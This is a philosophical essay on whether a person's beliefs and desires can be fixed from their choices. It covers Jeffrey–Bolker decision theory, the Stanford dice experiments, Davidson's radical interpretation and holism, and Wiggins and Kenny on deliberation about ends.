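The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that whenever an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, some pair of P and D fits them. In general, however, many other pairs fit them too. Given one pair, anyone can produce another by choosing constants a, b, c and d and calculating

P′(X) = P(X)(cD(X) + d)

D′(X) = (aD(X) + b) / (cD(X) + d)

The constants must meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be greater than 0, so that the order of desirability stays the same. Second, cD(X) + d must be greater than 0 for every proposition X that the agent considers possible, so that no such proposition gets a zero or negative probability. Third, cD(T) + d must equal 1, where T is a proposition that must be true, such as "either it will rain or it will not", so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

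Suppose Mara gives a dry Friday and a wet Friday probabilities of 0.5 each and desirabilities of 1 and −1 respectively. The desirability of T is then 0. Let a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5. These values meet all three conditions, so the formulas give a second description of her.

| | Probability, first description | Desirability, first description | Probability, second description | Desirability, second description |
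|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry Friday | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Wet Friday | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

On the first description, Mara thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, and likes a dry day as much as she dislikes a wet one. On the second, she thinks a dry day three times as likely as a wet one, and dislikes rain much more than she likes sunshine. Yet probability times desirability is the same on both descriptions, 0.5 for the dry day and −0.5 for the wet one, much as 0.2 × 10 and 0.5 × 4 gave the same product in the umbrella example.

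Ranking more than two outcomes would not distinguish the two descriptions. With these constants, propositions whose desirabilities were 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1 get new desirabilities of 2/3, 0.4, 0, −2/3 and −2, in the same order. Waiting until Mara learned something would not help either. In Jeffrey's theory, once she is certain of a proposition E, she ranks each proposition X by the desirability of X and E together, and both descriptions rank these conjunctions in the same order.

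How far the probabilities can move depends on how good and how bad the agent thinks things could get. If nothing is more desirable to Mara than 1 or less desirable than −1, and a = d = 1 and b = 0 as before, c can be any number between −1 and 1. Her probability of a dry Friday could then be anything strictly between 0 and 1. If her desirabilities run from −4 to 4, c has to lie between −0.25 and 0.25, which puts that probability between 0.375 and 0.625. If they have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c has to be 0, and the probabilities cannot change. Only the unit and zero point of desirability can then vary, as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

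### The Stanford dice

Experimenters met the same problem when they tried to measure how much people value money. In 1949 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee gave ten Harvard students and five National Guardsmen a version of poker dice in which they could win various sums or lose 5¢. They told the players the odds and assumed the players believed them. Mosteller and Nogee found that the students tended to avoid risk and the guardsmen tended to seek it, according to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*.

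But other psychologists were finding that gamblers' beliefs about their chances differ from the true odds. Suppose that a guardsman has a one in three chance of winning a prize and otherwise loses 5¢. A fair prize would be 10¢, but he is indifferent about playing when the prize is 9¢. His choice fits two explanations. If he believes the true odds, winning 9¢ must matter twice as much to him as losing 5¢, which suggests that he likes risk. If he instead values money in proportion to its amount, he must think that his chance of winning is about 0.36.

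Davidson and his Stanford colleague Patrick Suppes set out to improve on this experiment in 1954. Suppes (2006) recalls in *Memories of Donald Davidson* that neither had run an experiment before, so they brought in Sidney Siegel, a graduate student in psychology. Their basic ideas closely followed Ramsey's. They needed an event that their subjects would think exactly as likely as not. A coin did not work because people in pilot sessions often preferred to win on heads, so they made dice with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. Subjects did not mind which syllable they won on, and by Ramsey's reasoning this showed that they gave each a probability of one half.

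Nineteen male students each started a session with $2.00 of real money. They almost always chose between two gambles, so that any pleasure in gambling itself would affect both options equally. Because nobody could observe perfect indifference, the experimenters looked for the point at which one extra cent reversed a choice. For example, a student might prefer a gamble to win 15¢ or lose 12¢ over one to win 11¢ or lose 9¢, but switch when the 11¢ became 12¢.

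They set the utility of losing 4¢ at −1 and that of winning 6¢ at 1, then looked for the sums with utilities of −3, 3, −5 and 5. The two sides of the die are equally likely, so the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its two outcomes. If a student is indifferent between losing 4¢ for certain and a gamble on winning 6¢ or losing some larger sum, the larger loss has a utility of −3, because the average of 1 and −3 is −1. For the first subject, this loss was between 10¢ and 11¢, and the win with a utility of 3 was between 11¢ and 12¢. If he had valued money in proportion to its amount, the sums would have been 14¢ and 16¢.

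Davidson, Suppes and Siegel reported the results in *Decision Making: An Experimental Approach* (1957). They put bounds on the utility curves of fifteen of the nineteen students. Ten of the fifteen came back between a few days and several weeks later, and nine of them produced curves very similar to their first ones. The experimenters attributed the tenth result to the student's trouble with English. They concluded that, for some people in the right circumstances, utility can be measured.

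This is good evidence that Ramsey's method can work, and some evidence that people have stable preferences to measure. But it covers only bets of less than a dollar on a die made for the purpose. Moscati reports that reviewers doubted whether the results applied outside the laboratory, and in 1961 Suppes himself called such measurements too fragile to support the large claims made for utility theory. Suppes and Davidson had tried again in 1955 with seven music students, who chose between gambles for classical records. So many of the choices were intransitive that it was hard even to rank the records. Moscati thinks that most of the students probably found the records too similar.

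### Choices that changed with practice

In "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974), Davidson describes a later experiment he ran with Merrill Carlsmith. Subjects chose between every pair from a small set of alternatives, then did so again in several further sessions. They received no payment until the end, and the alternatives were complicated enough that they would not remember their earlier choices. Davidson and Carlsmith then counted the cycles, in which a subject had chosen a over b, b over c, and c over a.

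The cycles became rarer from session to session, and after six sessions every subject was almost perfectly consistent, although nobody had rewarded them for consistency or told them how they were doing. Davidson concluded that a static theory like Ramsey's could not predict choices accurately even under controlled conditions, because merely making choices changed people's later ones. He also found almost no inconsistencies when he pooled each person's choices and treated the option they chose more often in each pair as the one they really preferred. It looked as if the subjects had held consistent values from the start and got better at acting on them. He could not construct a formal theory to explain this, and gave up experimental psychology.

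The consistent ranking in the pooled choices does not show that people had settled preferences before the experiment. If they had formed their preferences by choosing, most of their choices from the later sessions would still agree with one another and could easily outweigh the earlier ones, so pooling would still produce a consistent ranking. The difference matters for a fixed premise set, because a ranking that already existed could have been written down before the first session, but one that the experiment helped to create could not. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a similar result in 1964. Their subjects, two Yale students, fitted expected utility theory better as they got used to the task, and the same two explanations are possible.

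In 1957 Davidson and his co-authors said that if their predictions failed, they would have to revise the formal model, the way they had applied it to people's behaviour, or both. Duhem had put physicists in the same position. By 1974 Davidson no longer thought that experimenters were free to give up consistency. He compared consistency to the conditions for measuring length. If "longer than" were not transitive, there would be no length to measure, and likewise he thought that we cannot make sense of a preference "except against a background of coherent attitudes". He doubted that anyone could say clearly what would convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time.

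In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Cyril chooses F over G, then G over H, then H over F. An observer can always avoid calling him inconsistent by supposing that he changed his mind before the last choice. But as Lee points out, Davidson's own results still allowed him to keep consistency as a useful simplification, as physicists do when they ignore friction, and accept that it fits some choices badly. Lee also thinks that later work counts against Davidson. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's preferences between the same gambles can reverse when the experimenter describes them differently. If an experimenter can predict such reversals from the wording, it is hard to believe that everybody just changed their mind.

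### Telling two descriptions apart

Mara may still have a definite belief about Friday's weather, such as a probability of exactly 0.2 for rain, even though her choice about the umbrella doesn't reveal it. Similarly, if we know only that a rectangle has an area of 2, it could be 1 by 2 or 0.5 by 4, but its sides still have definite lengths. Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, sees little difference between inferring the probabilities in somebody's beliefs and inferring those that govern radioactive decay. Nobody can observe either directly, and both take elaborate experiments to test.

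Mara's preferences don't settle which pair she has. This would mean that she has no definite pair only if there were nothing more to having beliefs and desires than having preferences. Someone who held that view could say that the table's two descriptions of her are equally true. But the view needs its own argument, and the failure of behaviourist definitions is a reason to be wary of it.

Whether it matters which description is right depends on what the list is for. Mara's sister can use either one to predict her choices, since both give the same preferences. A friend who wants to advise her needs to know which is right. If a reliable forecast gives a 0.75 chance of a dry day, the first description implies that Mara is too pessimistic and the friend should tell her so, but the second implies that she already has the chance right. Someone who builds an agent can write in whichever numbers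 they like.

A little evidence about Mara's beliefs would be enough to choose between the descriptions. Suppose her sister could establish that Mara thinks a dry Friday and a wet one equally likely. In the second description the probability of a dry day is 0.5(1 + c), which equals 0.5 only if c is 0. So one comparison of likelihood, between two outcomes that Mara does not find equally desirable, removes all the freedom in her probabilities. If her sister could find a prize that Mara values equally in any weather, she could get the comparison from Ramsey's gambles. She could also assume that Mara believes the forecast, as Mosteller and Nogee assumed that their players believed the odds. Davidson's principle of charity, that an interpreter should find people largely consistent and right about the world, is a more general assumption of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement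 to Anomalous Monism* notes, however, that the principle still allows more than one interpretation to fit all the evidence.

The obvious approach is to ask Mara which she thinks is more likely. Davidson thought that experimenters had to rely on language anyway. In a passage from "Thought and Talk" that Suppes quotes, a man offered an apple and a pear takes the apple. He may prefer apples, red things, whatever is on his left, or whatever he thinks is more expensive. Repeating the offer rules out some of these explanations, but only if the experimenter knows what the man would count as the same offer.

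Suppes replies that this is an ordinary problem of experimental design. A physicist who thinks a force is moving the particles in a cloud chamber also has to rule out other causes, and psychologists study which foods animals prefer without asking them anything. He is surely right about the apple, since the experimenter can swap the positions of the two pieces of fruit or offer a green apple. He also doubts that people can say much about why they make their most important decisions, which is a reason not to rely too much on what Mara reports. It is harder to see how an experimenter could do without words if the alternatives were "a good working life" and "being a good daughter". But if Mara's sister relies on words, she has to know what Mara means by "likely" and "good", as well as what Mara believes and wants. Davidson concluded that an interpreter would have to work out meanings, beliefs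 and desires together.

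## Davidson on why attitudes come only in systems, 1970–1995

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson proposed a starting point for an interpreter who has to work out a stranger's meanings, beliefs and desires together. In his example, Kurt, a German speaker, says "Es regnet" on a Saturday at noon, and the interpreter knows no German. She cannot tell what he believes without knowing what his words mean, or what they mean without knowing what he believes. But she may be able to tell that he holds the sentence true, that is, that he accepts it, whatever it means. Davidson is still relying on an attitude here, since holding a sentence true is one, but an interpreter can recognise it before she understands a word.

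Kurt accepts "Es regnet" because of what it means and what he believes. If it means that it is raining, he believes that it is raining, and if it means that lunch is ready, he believes that lunch is ready. As with the umbrella, there is one observation and there are two unknowns. Davidson's solution is to keep one of the unknowns as steady as possible. The interpreter assumes that Kurt and his neighbours are mostly right about what is going on around them, and watches when they accept the sentence. If they accept it when it is raining nearby and reject it otherwise, she can conclude:

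"Es regnet", spoken by x at time t, is true if and only if it is raining near x at t.

She needs a theory that implies a statement like this for every German sentence. Davidson suggests she look first for the words that mean "not", "and" and "every", which she can identify from patterns in which sentences people accept and reject together. She then turns to sentences like "Es regnet", which people accept at some times and not at others. She leaves until last sentences like "Bridges are expensive", which people accept or reject whatever is happening around them.

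The match will not be perfect, because Kurt might see a garden sprinkler through the window and say "Es regnet" on a dry day. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, gives the example of someone who says "Lo, a rabbit" on seeing a hedgehog. If the interpreter has had no trouble taking "rabbit" to mean rabbit on other occasions, and the speaker could not see the animal's head, it is simpler to suppose that the speaker made a mistake than that he meant something else by "rabbit".

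This is the principle of charity. In "Mental Events" Davidson writes that the interpreter looks for a theory that finds the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by the interpreter's own standards. He thinks she has no alternative, although the principle's name suggests generosity. Somebody who mistakes a hedgehog for a rabbit must know a fair amount about rabbits, for instance that they are animals and smaller than horses. If he were wrong about all of that too, we would have no reason to say that his mistake was about rabbits.

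It is less clear how much agreement charity requires. Davidson's wording suggests a strong reading, on which the interpreter should make the speaker agree with her as much as possible. On a weaker reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Richard Grandy, she should only avoid attributing errors to the speaker that she cannot explain. The two readings differ over a medieval farmer who says that the sun goes round the earth. The strong reading treats his apparent error as a reason to doubt that he means what his words seem to say, while the weaker one does not, because what he could see explains the error. The weaker reading is more plausible, and it still implies that nobody could be wrong or irrational about nearly everything.

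Davidson's principle of charity makes it easier to list another person's premises, because we can assume that she shares most of our obvious beliefs. Mara's sister, for example, never has to ask whether Mara believes that trains are bigger than shoes.

### How much one belief requires

In "Mental Events", published three years before "Radical Interpretation", Davidson considers how one might define the belief that there is life on Mars without using mental terms. Suppose we say that a man believes this if he produces the sound "Yes" whenever somebody near him produces the sounds "Is there life on Mars?" This works only if he understands English, makes the sound intentionally, and is answering the question. We can add these conditions to the definition, but they are all mental, and defining them requires further mental conditions, such as that he is paying attention. Chisholm and Geach had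 found that a definition of belief has to mention desire, and Davidson adds that it has to mention many other mental conditions too.

Davidson also makes a claim about content, which he introduces by comparing attitudes to lengths. A physicist whose tests made "longer than" look intransitive could blame the tests or decide that the rods she measured were not rigid, and Davidson thinks nothing forces her to choose one over the other. This is Duhem's point about testing. But Davidson thinks attitudes also depend on one another for their content, because the content of an attitude "derives from its place in the pattern". A rod's length does not depend on the other rods, but Mara's belief that the train takes three hours would not be about a train if she had no other beliefs about trains.

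In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson asks what a creature must believe to wonder whether a gun is loaded. Presumably it must believe that a gun is a weapon and a physical object that lasts for some time. He thinks the creature must have endlessly many such beliefs, but he declines to insist on any particular list, so there need be no single belief that every such creature must have.

### Revising what somebody believed

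Charity may not lead every interpreter to the same theory. In *Word and Object* (1960) Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached part of a rabbit" fits what they say equally well if the linguist also changes how he translates words like "same" and "another". Quine concluded that conflicting translations of a whole language could fit all possible evidence, and that no further fact would make one of them right. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

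Davidson accepted that interpretation is indeterminate too, but the clearest cases did not worry him. If everything has exactly one shadow, an interpreter could take each of Mara's names to refer to a thing's shadow rather than the thing itself, and adjust the rest of her words to match. "Big Ben is tall" would then mean that the shadow of Big Ben is the shadow of something tall, which is true exactly when Big Ben is tall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson regards such schemes as different notations, and takes meaning to be whatever they have in common. The two descriptions of Mara that Jeffrey's theory allows are harder to dismiss, since they differ on how likely she thinks rain is.

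Davidson objects that an interpreter who fixed a scheme in advance could not change her mind when she learned more. He does not rest his case on indeterminacy, because if several schemes were equally good, she could just pick one and keep to it. Suppose Mara's sister writes down in March, as item A, that Mara wants to design bridges. By December Mara is working for the new firm, which has offered her a bridge, but she has asked to go on checking drawings. Her sister might conclude that Mara has changed, or that in March Mara wanted to get away from her manager and gave bridges as a more respectable reason. If the second is right, item A was false when her sister wrote it down, although she had good evidence for it and nothing that happened in March has changed. An interpreter would need all the evidence there could ever be to be sure of choosing a scheme she would never want to revise.

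This shows that nobody can certify a list of Mara's premises as final, which matters to anyone who has to rely on one, but there may still be a correct list. An archaeologist may redate a pot several times, even though it was made in one particular year. A follower of Davidson could reply that attitudes are unlike pots, because there is nothing more to having them than what a fully informed interpreter could find out. But then all the evidence together would settle what Mara wanted in March, apart from differences like the one about shadows, so a correct list would exist even though nobody could finish checking it.

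### Fainting fits and sunburn

Davidson thinks that attitudes depend on the outside world as well as on one another. In his view, the world interrupts what people think and do, and it helps determine what their thoughts are about.

Psychologists and everyone else rely on generalisations that hold if other things are equal, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example that believing one is pregnant causes people to stop smoking. Davidson accepts such generalisations, but he denies that anyone could turn them into strict laws by spelling out what "other things being equal" covers. A strict law mentions everything that could prevent the effect. It can be probabilistic, as long as nothing further would explain why the effect happened on one occasion and not on another.

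Suppose a psychologist proposes a law of the form

M1 and M2 → M3

where M1 is Mara's wanting to accept the job, M2 is her believing that the deadline is in five minutes, and M3 is her deciding to send the email now. If Mara faints, M1 and M2 may be true without M3 following. The psychologist can't deal with this by adding another belief or desire on the left, because the fainting fit was neither. He would have to add a physical condition, P1, for instance that enough blood is reaching her brain:

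P1 and M1 and M2 → M3

A law that makes an exception for fainting is no longer purely psychological. The possibility of fainting therefore rules out strict laws that mention only attitudes, which is why Davidson denies that the mental is a closed system. It does not rule out strict laws that mix the mental with the physical, so he needs a separate argument against those.

Davidson thinks that other fields, like psychology, have generalisations whose exceptions they cannot list. He calls a generalisation homonomic if scientists could make it more precise in the same vocabulary, and heteronomic if they could do so only by changing to another vocabulary. He finds homonomic generalisations in physics, but supposes that most practical knowledge and most of science is heteronomic. For example, earthquakes can affect house prices, but a theory of house prices cannot predict earthquakes.

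In his later work, Davidson came to think that the content of a belief also depends partly on what causes it, and so on the external world as well as what is inside the believer's head. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987) he compares this with sunburn. Two patches of damaged skin can be exactly alike even though only one is sunburnt, because only one was damaged by the sun. Similarly, a belief is about trains partly because trains played the right part in causing it or similar beliefs.

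The difficulty is that every belief has many causes. Mara's belief that a train is arriving is caused by the light reaching her eyes, the train, the driver, the building of the railway and, ultimately, the Big Bang. Ludwig explains that Davidson's answer, triangulation, involves a second person. When two people respond similarly to something, and also respond to each other's responses, their thoughts are about the thing where the two lines of causes meet. Mara and a child learning the word "train" are looking from different places, so different light reaches their eyes, but the same train causes them both to say the word.

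Ludwig doubts that this is enough. Two people watching television together are responding to many of the same causes, including the light just in front of the screen and the signal in the cable box, and the nearest of these is not usually what they are thinking about. Claudine Verheggen, whose account of Davidson he is discussing, replies that people can settle which cause matters only if they are already talking to one another and understand that they might be mistaken. That makes the theory more plausible, but it then explains less about how people first came to have definite thoughts.

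Causes probably make some difference, even if the details are wrong. They also help explain how people with very different opinions can think about the same thing. A railway enthusiast and someone who is terrified of trains may disagree about nearly everything to do with them, but trains caused both people's beliefs. When Mara's sister writes "the train takes three hours", she can rely on both of them having learned the word "train" from the same kind of thing. She does not have to list everything Mara believes about trains to say which belief she means.

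### Holism about desires and values

It is less obvious why an interpreter must find the speaker a lover of the good. In *Intention* (1957), a book that influenced Davidson, Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what it is for, he says he just wants it. If he can't mention anything he finds good about having the mud, it is hard to believe that we have understood him.

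Davidson took a similar view in "Expressing Evaluations", a 1984 lecture. He regarded a value judgement as the natural way to express a desire, so Mara can express her wish to design bridges by saying that doing so would be good. He concluded that interpreters have to match other people's values with their own, as they do with beliefs, and that they must agree about enough for their differences to make sense. In "The Objectivity of Values" (1995) he argued that value judgements are objectively true or false. He distinguished this from realism about values, roughly the view that values are among the things that exist in the world.

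The argument from interpretation to objectivity has a gap, because even if two people must share some values to understand each other, it doesn't follow that those values are correct. For beliefs, Davidson can appeal to their causes. People who regularly accept "Es regnet" when it rains are responding to the weather as well as agreeing with each other. It is harder to say what comparable cause lies behind their agreement that cruelty is bad. The agreement that interpretation requires is also too general to help much in listing an agent's premises. Mara and her sister both think it matters to see their father and to have satisfying work, but they may understand each other and still disagree about which matters more on Friday.

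Philosophers use "pro-attitude" for desires, values and other attitudes in favour of something. Davidson thought that a person's pro-attitudes depend on one another as well as on their beliefs. His readers disagree about this, and in *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016), written with Verheggen, Robert Myers argues that Davidson was wrong to make pro-attitudes depend on one another. On Myers's reading, a desire is a disposition to act that responds to what a person believes she has reason to do. If Mara stopped believing she had any reason to visit her father every month, her desire to do so should fade, and this need not involve her other desires.

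Readers who stress Davidson's debt to Anscombe think he was right, because on their interpretation every desire includes the view that its object is desirable. Mara, for example, might say that designing bridges is desirable because she wants to make something useful that will outlast her. If she came to think that this didn't matter, she might no longer see the point of designing bridges. On this interpretation, her desires would support one another much as beliefs do. Ludwig doubts that Davidson held the view Myers attributes to him. He thinks Davidson may simply have relied on a more sophisticated decision theory, and that such a theory can handle the cases that led Myers to his own view.

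The Anscombean reading makes the best sense of Mara's wish. It implies that a list containing only her wish to design bridges would leave out something important, which is what would make her give up that wish. But someone could still list her desires. Her sister could add that Mara wants to make something useful and lasting, and perhaps why she wants that, and nothing in Davidson's argument shows that the list could never be long enough.

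### Some or all

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked holism in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). One argument they criticized starts from a fairly modest premise.

1. To have a belief, a person must have some of the beliefs connected with it.
2. There is no principled way to separate the connected beliefs that she must have from those that she need not have.
3. So she must have all of them.

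Molecularists accept the first step and deny the second. In an example from Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, a molecularist might say that "chase" means "try to catch", so nobody can believe that a dog is chasing a cat without having beliefs about trying and catching. Holists reply that this relies on a distinction between truths of meaning and other truths, which Quine had rejected. But even if Quine was right, their conclusion doesn't follow, just as the lack of a principled line between short and tall people doesn't imply that everybody is tall.

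In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stephen Stich described a case that seems to support the first step. As a young woman, Mrs T was deeply shocked when an assassin killed President McKinley in 1901. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before she died, she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but not whether he was alive or dead, or what an assassination was, and she no longer knew what death is. It seems wrong to say she still believed McKinley was assassinated, although she was sure of the sentence. In a remark that Ludwig quotes, Stich says her belief became "less and less content-identical with mine".

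The case of Mrs T is good evidence that a person needs some related beliefs to hold a given belief, and that there may be no exact point at which too few remain. It is not evidence that a person needs all of them. If Mrs T had first forgotten the name of the city where McKinley was shot, nobody would have doubted that she believed he had been assassinated.

Fodor and Lepore also argued that the conclusion, step 3, would be disastrous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) lists several consequences. If the content of each belief depended on all the others, two people with different beliefs could never disagree about anything, because they would never have the same claim in mind. Nobody could draw a new conclusion from what they already believed, since adding the conclusion would change what the premises meant. Psychologists could not say that thirsty people who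 believe there is water in front of them tend to drink it, because no two people would share that belief.

Extreme holism would also defeat the argument from Mara's case that no list of premises is ever complete. Tuesday's list looks incomplete because Mara still has all six attitudes on Wednesday, yet they no longer support taking the job. If the doctor's news had changed the content of all her beliefs and desires, she would no longer have those six attitudes, and the example would show only that a new set of premises can support a new decision.

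Ludwig argues that they should reject extreme holism anyway, because it contradicts itself. On his view, someone has two beliefs, and not just one, only if it is possible to have at least one of them without the other. For example, a person can believe that something is an animal without believing that it is a giraffe, so these are two beliefs even if nobody could have the second without the first. But according to extreme holism, no one could keep any of their beliefs while losing another. By Ludwig's test, each person would then have only one belief, whereas holists say that every believer has many.

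A holist might answer that beliefs are like knots in a net, where there are many knots even if pulling on one moves all the others. Ludwig replies that we can count knots because we can tell where each one is without knowing how the others are arranged. To count beliefs in the same way, we would need to tell them apart without mentioning their contents, and he doesn't think anybody has explained how to do that. His test plausibly describes how people ordinarily count beliefs, although a determined holist could reject it.

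Davidson refuses to list the beliefs one needs to wonder about a gun, and this already suggests a reply to Fodor and Lepore. They distinguish the claim that nobody could believe p without certain particular beliefs from the claim that nobody could believe p without some other beliefs. They think holists must mean the first, because the second leaves open which beliefs are needed. Davidson's position falls between the two. The other beliefs have to be suitably related to p, but different people can have different ones, just as two meetings of a committee can both have a quorum without sharing any members. In *Davidson's Holism*, Malpas quotes him as calling his form of holism "mainly a logical constraint", although Malpas himself would like holism to explain far more.

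Moderate holists go further and say that content can depend on all of a person's beliefs without changing whenever one of them does, just as an election result depends on all the votes but usually would have been the same if one person had voted differently. Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, argues that critics usually take holism to mean that any change in belief changes content, and that holists need not accept this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* puts it, the function from a person's beliefs to what they mean need not be one-to-one, and if it isn't, the worries about disagreement and changes of mind are much less pressing. This seems to be the best reply. Moderate holists must still say which changes in belief affect content, but so must people who think that content depends on only a few beliefs.

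Other replies are less successful. Many holists say that people can communicate because their meanings are similar, if never identical. Two people might both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets, and so mean much the same by "cat". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an extreme holist is not entitled to say that they share these beliefs, since that would require them to mean the same by "mammal" and "pet". Akeel Bilgrami suggests that only some beliefs matter in any given conversation. If somebody offers Mara sugar for her coffee, it matters only that they both think sugar is sweet. One objection is that this seems to guarantee that the beliefs that matter in a conversation are true. If two people discussing where sugar comes from both wrongly believe that it all comes from sugar cane, their agreement should not make them right.

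### Holism and strict laws

In 1970 Davidson described the holism of the mental as a "clue" to why no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. Philosophers have since tried to work out how holism supports that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on his theory, which Steven Yalowitz revised in May 2025, reviews several suggestions and finds no fully convincing argument for Davidson's conclusion in any of them.

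Indeterminacy of interpretation does not rule out strict laws linking mental and physical states. If several interpretations of Mara fit all the physical facts equally well, there could still be a law that whenever her brain is in a certain state, one of those interpretations is correct, or a law that covers only what they have in common. Davidson said that there would be no strict laws even if interpretation were determinate. He later argued that the causal character of mental concepts excludes strict laws, because when we explain an action we select the causes that make sense of it and ignore the rest. According to the encyclopedia, he repeated this claim in many places without arguing for it.

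Jaegwon Kim (1985) appealed to rationality instead. Suppose Mara believes that the trains are running normally, and that if they are, the journey takes three hours. We could hardly credit her with both beliefs and deny that she believes the journey takes three hours. Kim thinks that this connection holds necessarily. If strict laws paired each of these beliefs with a state of her brain, a physical law leading from the brain states paired with the first two beliefs to the one paired with the third would explain why she has the third belief, given the first two. But physical laws could have been different, and Kim thinks that such laws cannot explain a necessary connection. He concludes that no laws pair beliefs with brain states.

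The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Kim treats the connection between Mara's beliefs as exceptionless, which Davidson would not, since people do sometimes fail to draw obvious conclusions. It finds a version that allows for exceptions promising, but leaves open whether one generalisation with exceptions can explain another. (McDowell and William Child offer different readings, which turn on whether anyone could state the principles of rationality completely.)

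According to the encyclopedia, Davidson acknowledged in "Could There Be a Science of Rationality?" (1995) that holism alone does not rule out strict laws, because all systems of measurement are holistic. Weights form such a system, for example, and physicists have still found strict laws about them.

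## Wiggins and Williams on deliberation that changes its own premises, 1962–1980

Davidson's interpreter tries to find out what a person already believes and wants. But people also think about what they want, and sometimes want something different afterwards. If Mara's ends can change while she deliberates, a list of them that is accurate on Tuesday may be out of date by Friday, even if nothing else has happened.

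Aristotle seems to rule out deliberation that changes its own premises. In W. D. Ross's translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes, "We deliberate not about ends but about means." Doctors do not consider whether to heal, or statesmen whether to produce law and order; they assume the end and look for a way to reach it. On Agnes Callard's reading of Aristotle, the end stays fixed throughout deliberation, which she likens to constructing a square inside a circle. A geometer has to follow rules that guarantee a square, and can't just draw something that looks like one. Similarly, someone who wants to be healthy or wealthy has to get there in a way that keeps health or wealth good for her.

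In the 1950s, the British scholar D. J. Allan found two patterns of practical reasoning in Aristotle's work. In one, the agent applies a general rule to a case. Dry food is good for people, and this is dry food, so he eats it. In the other, he starts from an end and looks for a means. He needs a covering, and a cloak is a covering, so he makes a cloak. In both patterns, the main premise is in place before the reasoning starts. If all practical reasoning were like this, whoever wrote Mara's list would only have to keep the facts up to date.

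Many philosophers with no interest in interpreting Aristotle hold a similar view. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that people's choice of means to their ends can be more or less rational, but their ends cannot. An instrumentalist can accept that Mara's ends change, as they might after a blow to the head, but would deny that Mara could reason her way to better ones, except by noticing that some of her ends get in the way of others.

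The title of a 1962 paper by the Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai, "Deliberation Is of Ends", contradicts Aristotle's claim that we deliberate about means and not ends. In a footnote to *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams credits Kolnai with the point that merely discovering that an action would cause some end is not practical reasoning. Someone with no plans to travel can learn from a timetable that a train goes to London. Williams thinks a clearer case of practical reasoning is working out which way of getting what one wants would be cheapest or most pleasant. That depends on what else one wants, so even choosing a means usually involves weighing several ends.

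This is right, but it doesn't show that deliberation changes anyone's ends. A traveller could weigh speed against comfort even if she had settled long ago how much each mattered to her, and those weights could go on a list with everything else. Anyone who thinks we deliberate about ends in a sense that threatens the list has to show that deliberation can change what the agent is aiming at.

### Ends too vague to have means

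David Wiggins argued for this in "Deliberation and Practical Reason", published in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society* for 1975–76 and revised in 1980. He thinks translations like Ross's are misleading. The Greek phrase that Ross translates as "means" is closer to "what is toward the end", and Wiggins says it covers both means to an end and constituents of it. In a passage he cites from Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, a doctor rubs a patient to make him warm, and warmth may be a part of health. If it is, rubbing is a means to health and warmth is a constituent of it. So a doctor who never asks whether to heal may still have to ask what healing would amount to for a patient who can be free of pain or able to walk, but not both.

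Aristotle also says that people's choices reveal their characters better than their actions do. Wiggins takes this as evidence for his reading, because the remark would be odd if choice were only of means. We learn little about a burglar's character from his choice of a ladder over a crowbar, but a lot from what he thinks a good life consists of, which his choices also express on Wiggins's reading.

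Wiggins's main argument does not depend on the Greek. He says that people often start with only a very vague description of what they want, such as a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday. They can't look for the means until they decide what would count as one. Someone who wants an interesting holiday has to settle on, say, a week's walking in the Pyrenees before they can look for flights. If the flights cost too much, they may reconsider what kind of holiday they want, perhaps several times. Wiggins thinks that most of the difficulty in deliberating lies in finding a good specification of the end, and that finding the means afterwards is comparatively routine. He thinks the comparison with geometry fails here, since a geometer knows what a square is before she starts.

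Aristotle could be right that the end stays fixed, and Wiggins could be right that deliberation specifies it. Mara wants a good working life on both Tuesday and Friday, but her view of what that would be has changed in between. Whoever writes her list can safely include "a good working life", but that end doesn't settle whether she should take the job. "Designing bridges" does settle it, but she may give up that end on Thursday.

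### Kenny's train to London

Anthony Kenny reached a similar problem from the direction of logic. In "Practical Inference" (1966), he considers a man who reasons roughly like this:

1. I am to be in London by 4.15.
2. If I catch the 2.30, I'll be in London by 4.15.
3. So I'll catch the 2.30.

With L for being in London by 4.15 and T for catching the 2.30, the pattern is

L
T → L
therefore, T

As ordinary deduction this is a mistake, like concluding that it rained because the street is wet. Yet the man's reasoning seems good. Kenny explains this by saying that practical reasoning has a different purpose. Deductive rules keep us from going from something true to something false, whereas practical rules keep us from going from a plan that would satisfy our aims to one that would not. Catching the 2.30 is satisfactory for the aim of being in London by 4.15 because it guarantees that the man will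 be there by then.

Suppose that the man also wants to do some work on the way (W), and that the 2.30 is too crowded to work on, so that T → not-W. Statements 1 and 2 are still true, but catching the 2.30 is no longer satisfactory, because a satisfactory plan would now have to guarantee both L and W. Adding premises to a valid deduction cannot make it invalid, because the original premises still imply the conclusion. In Kenny's logic the plan has to imply the aims, so a new aim can defeat practical reasoning even when every fact in it is certain.

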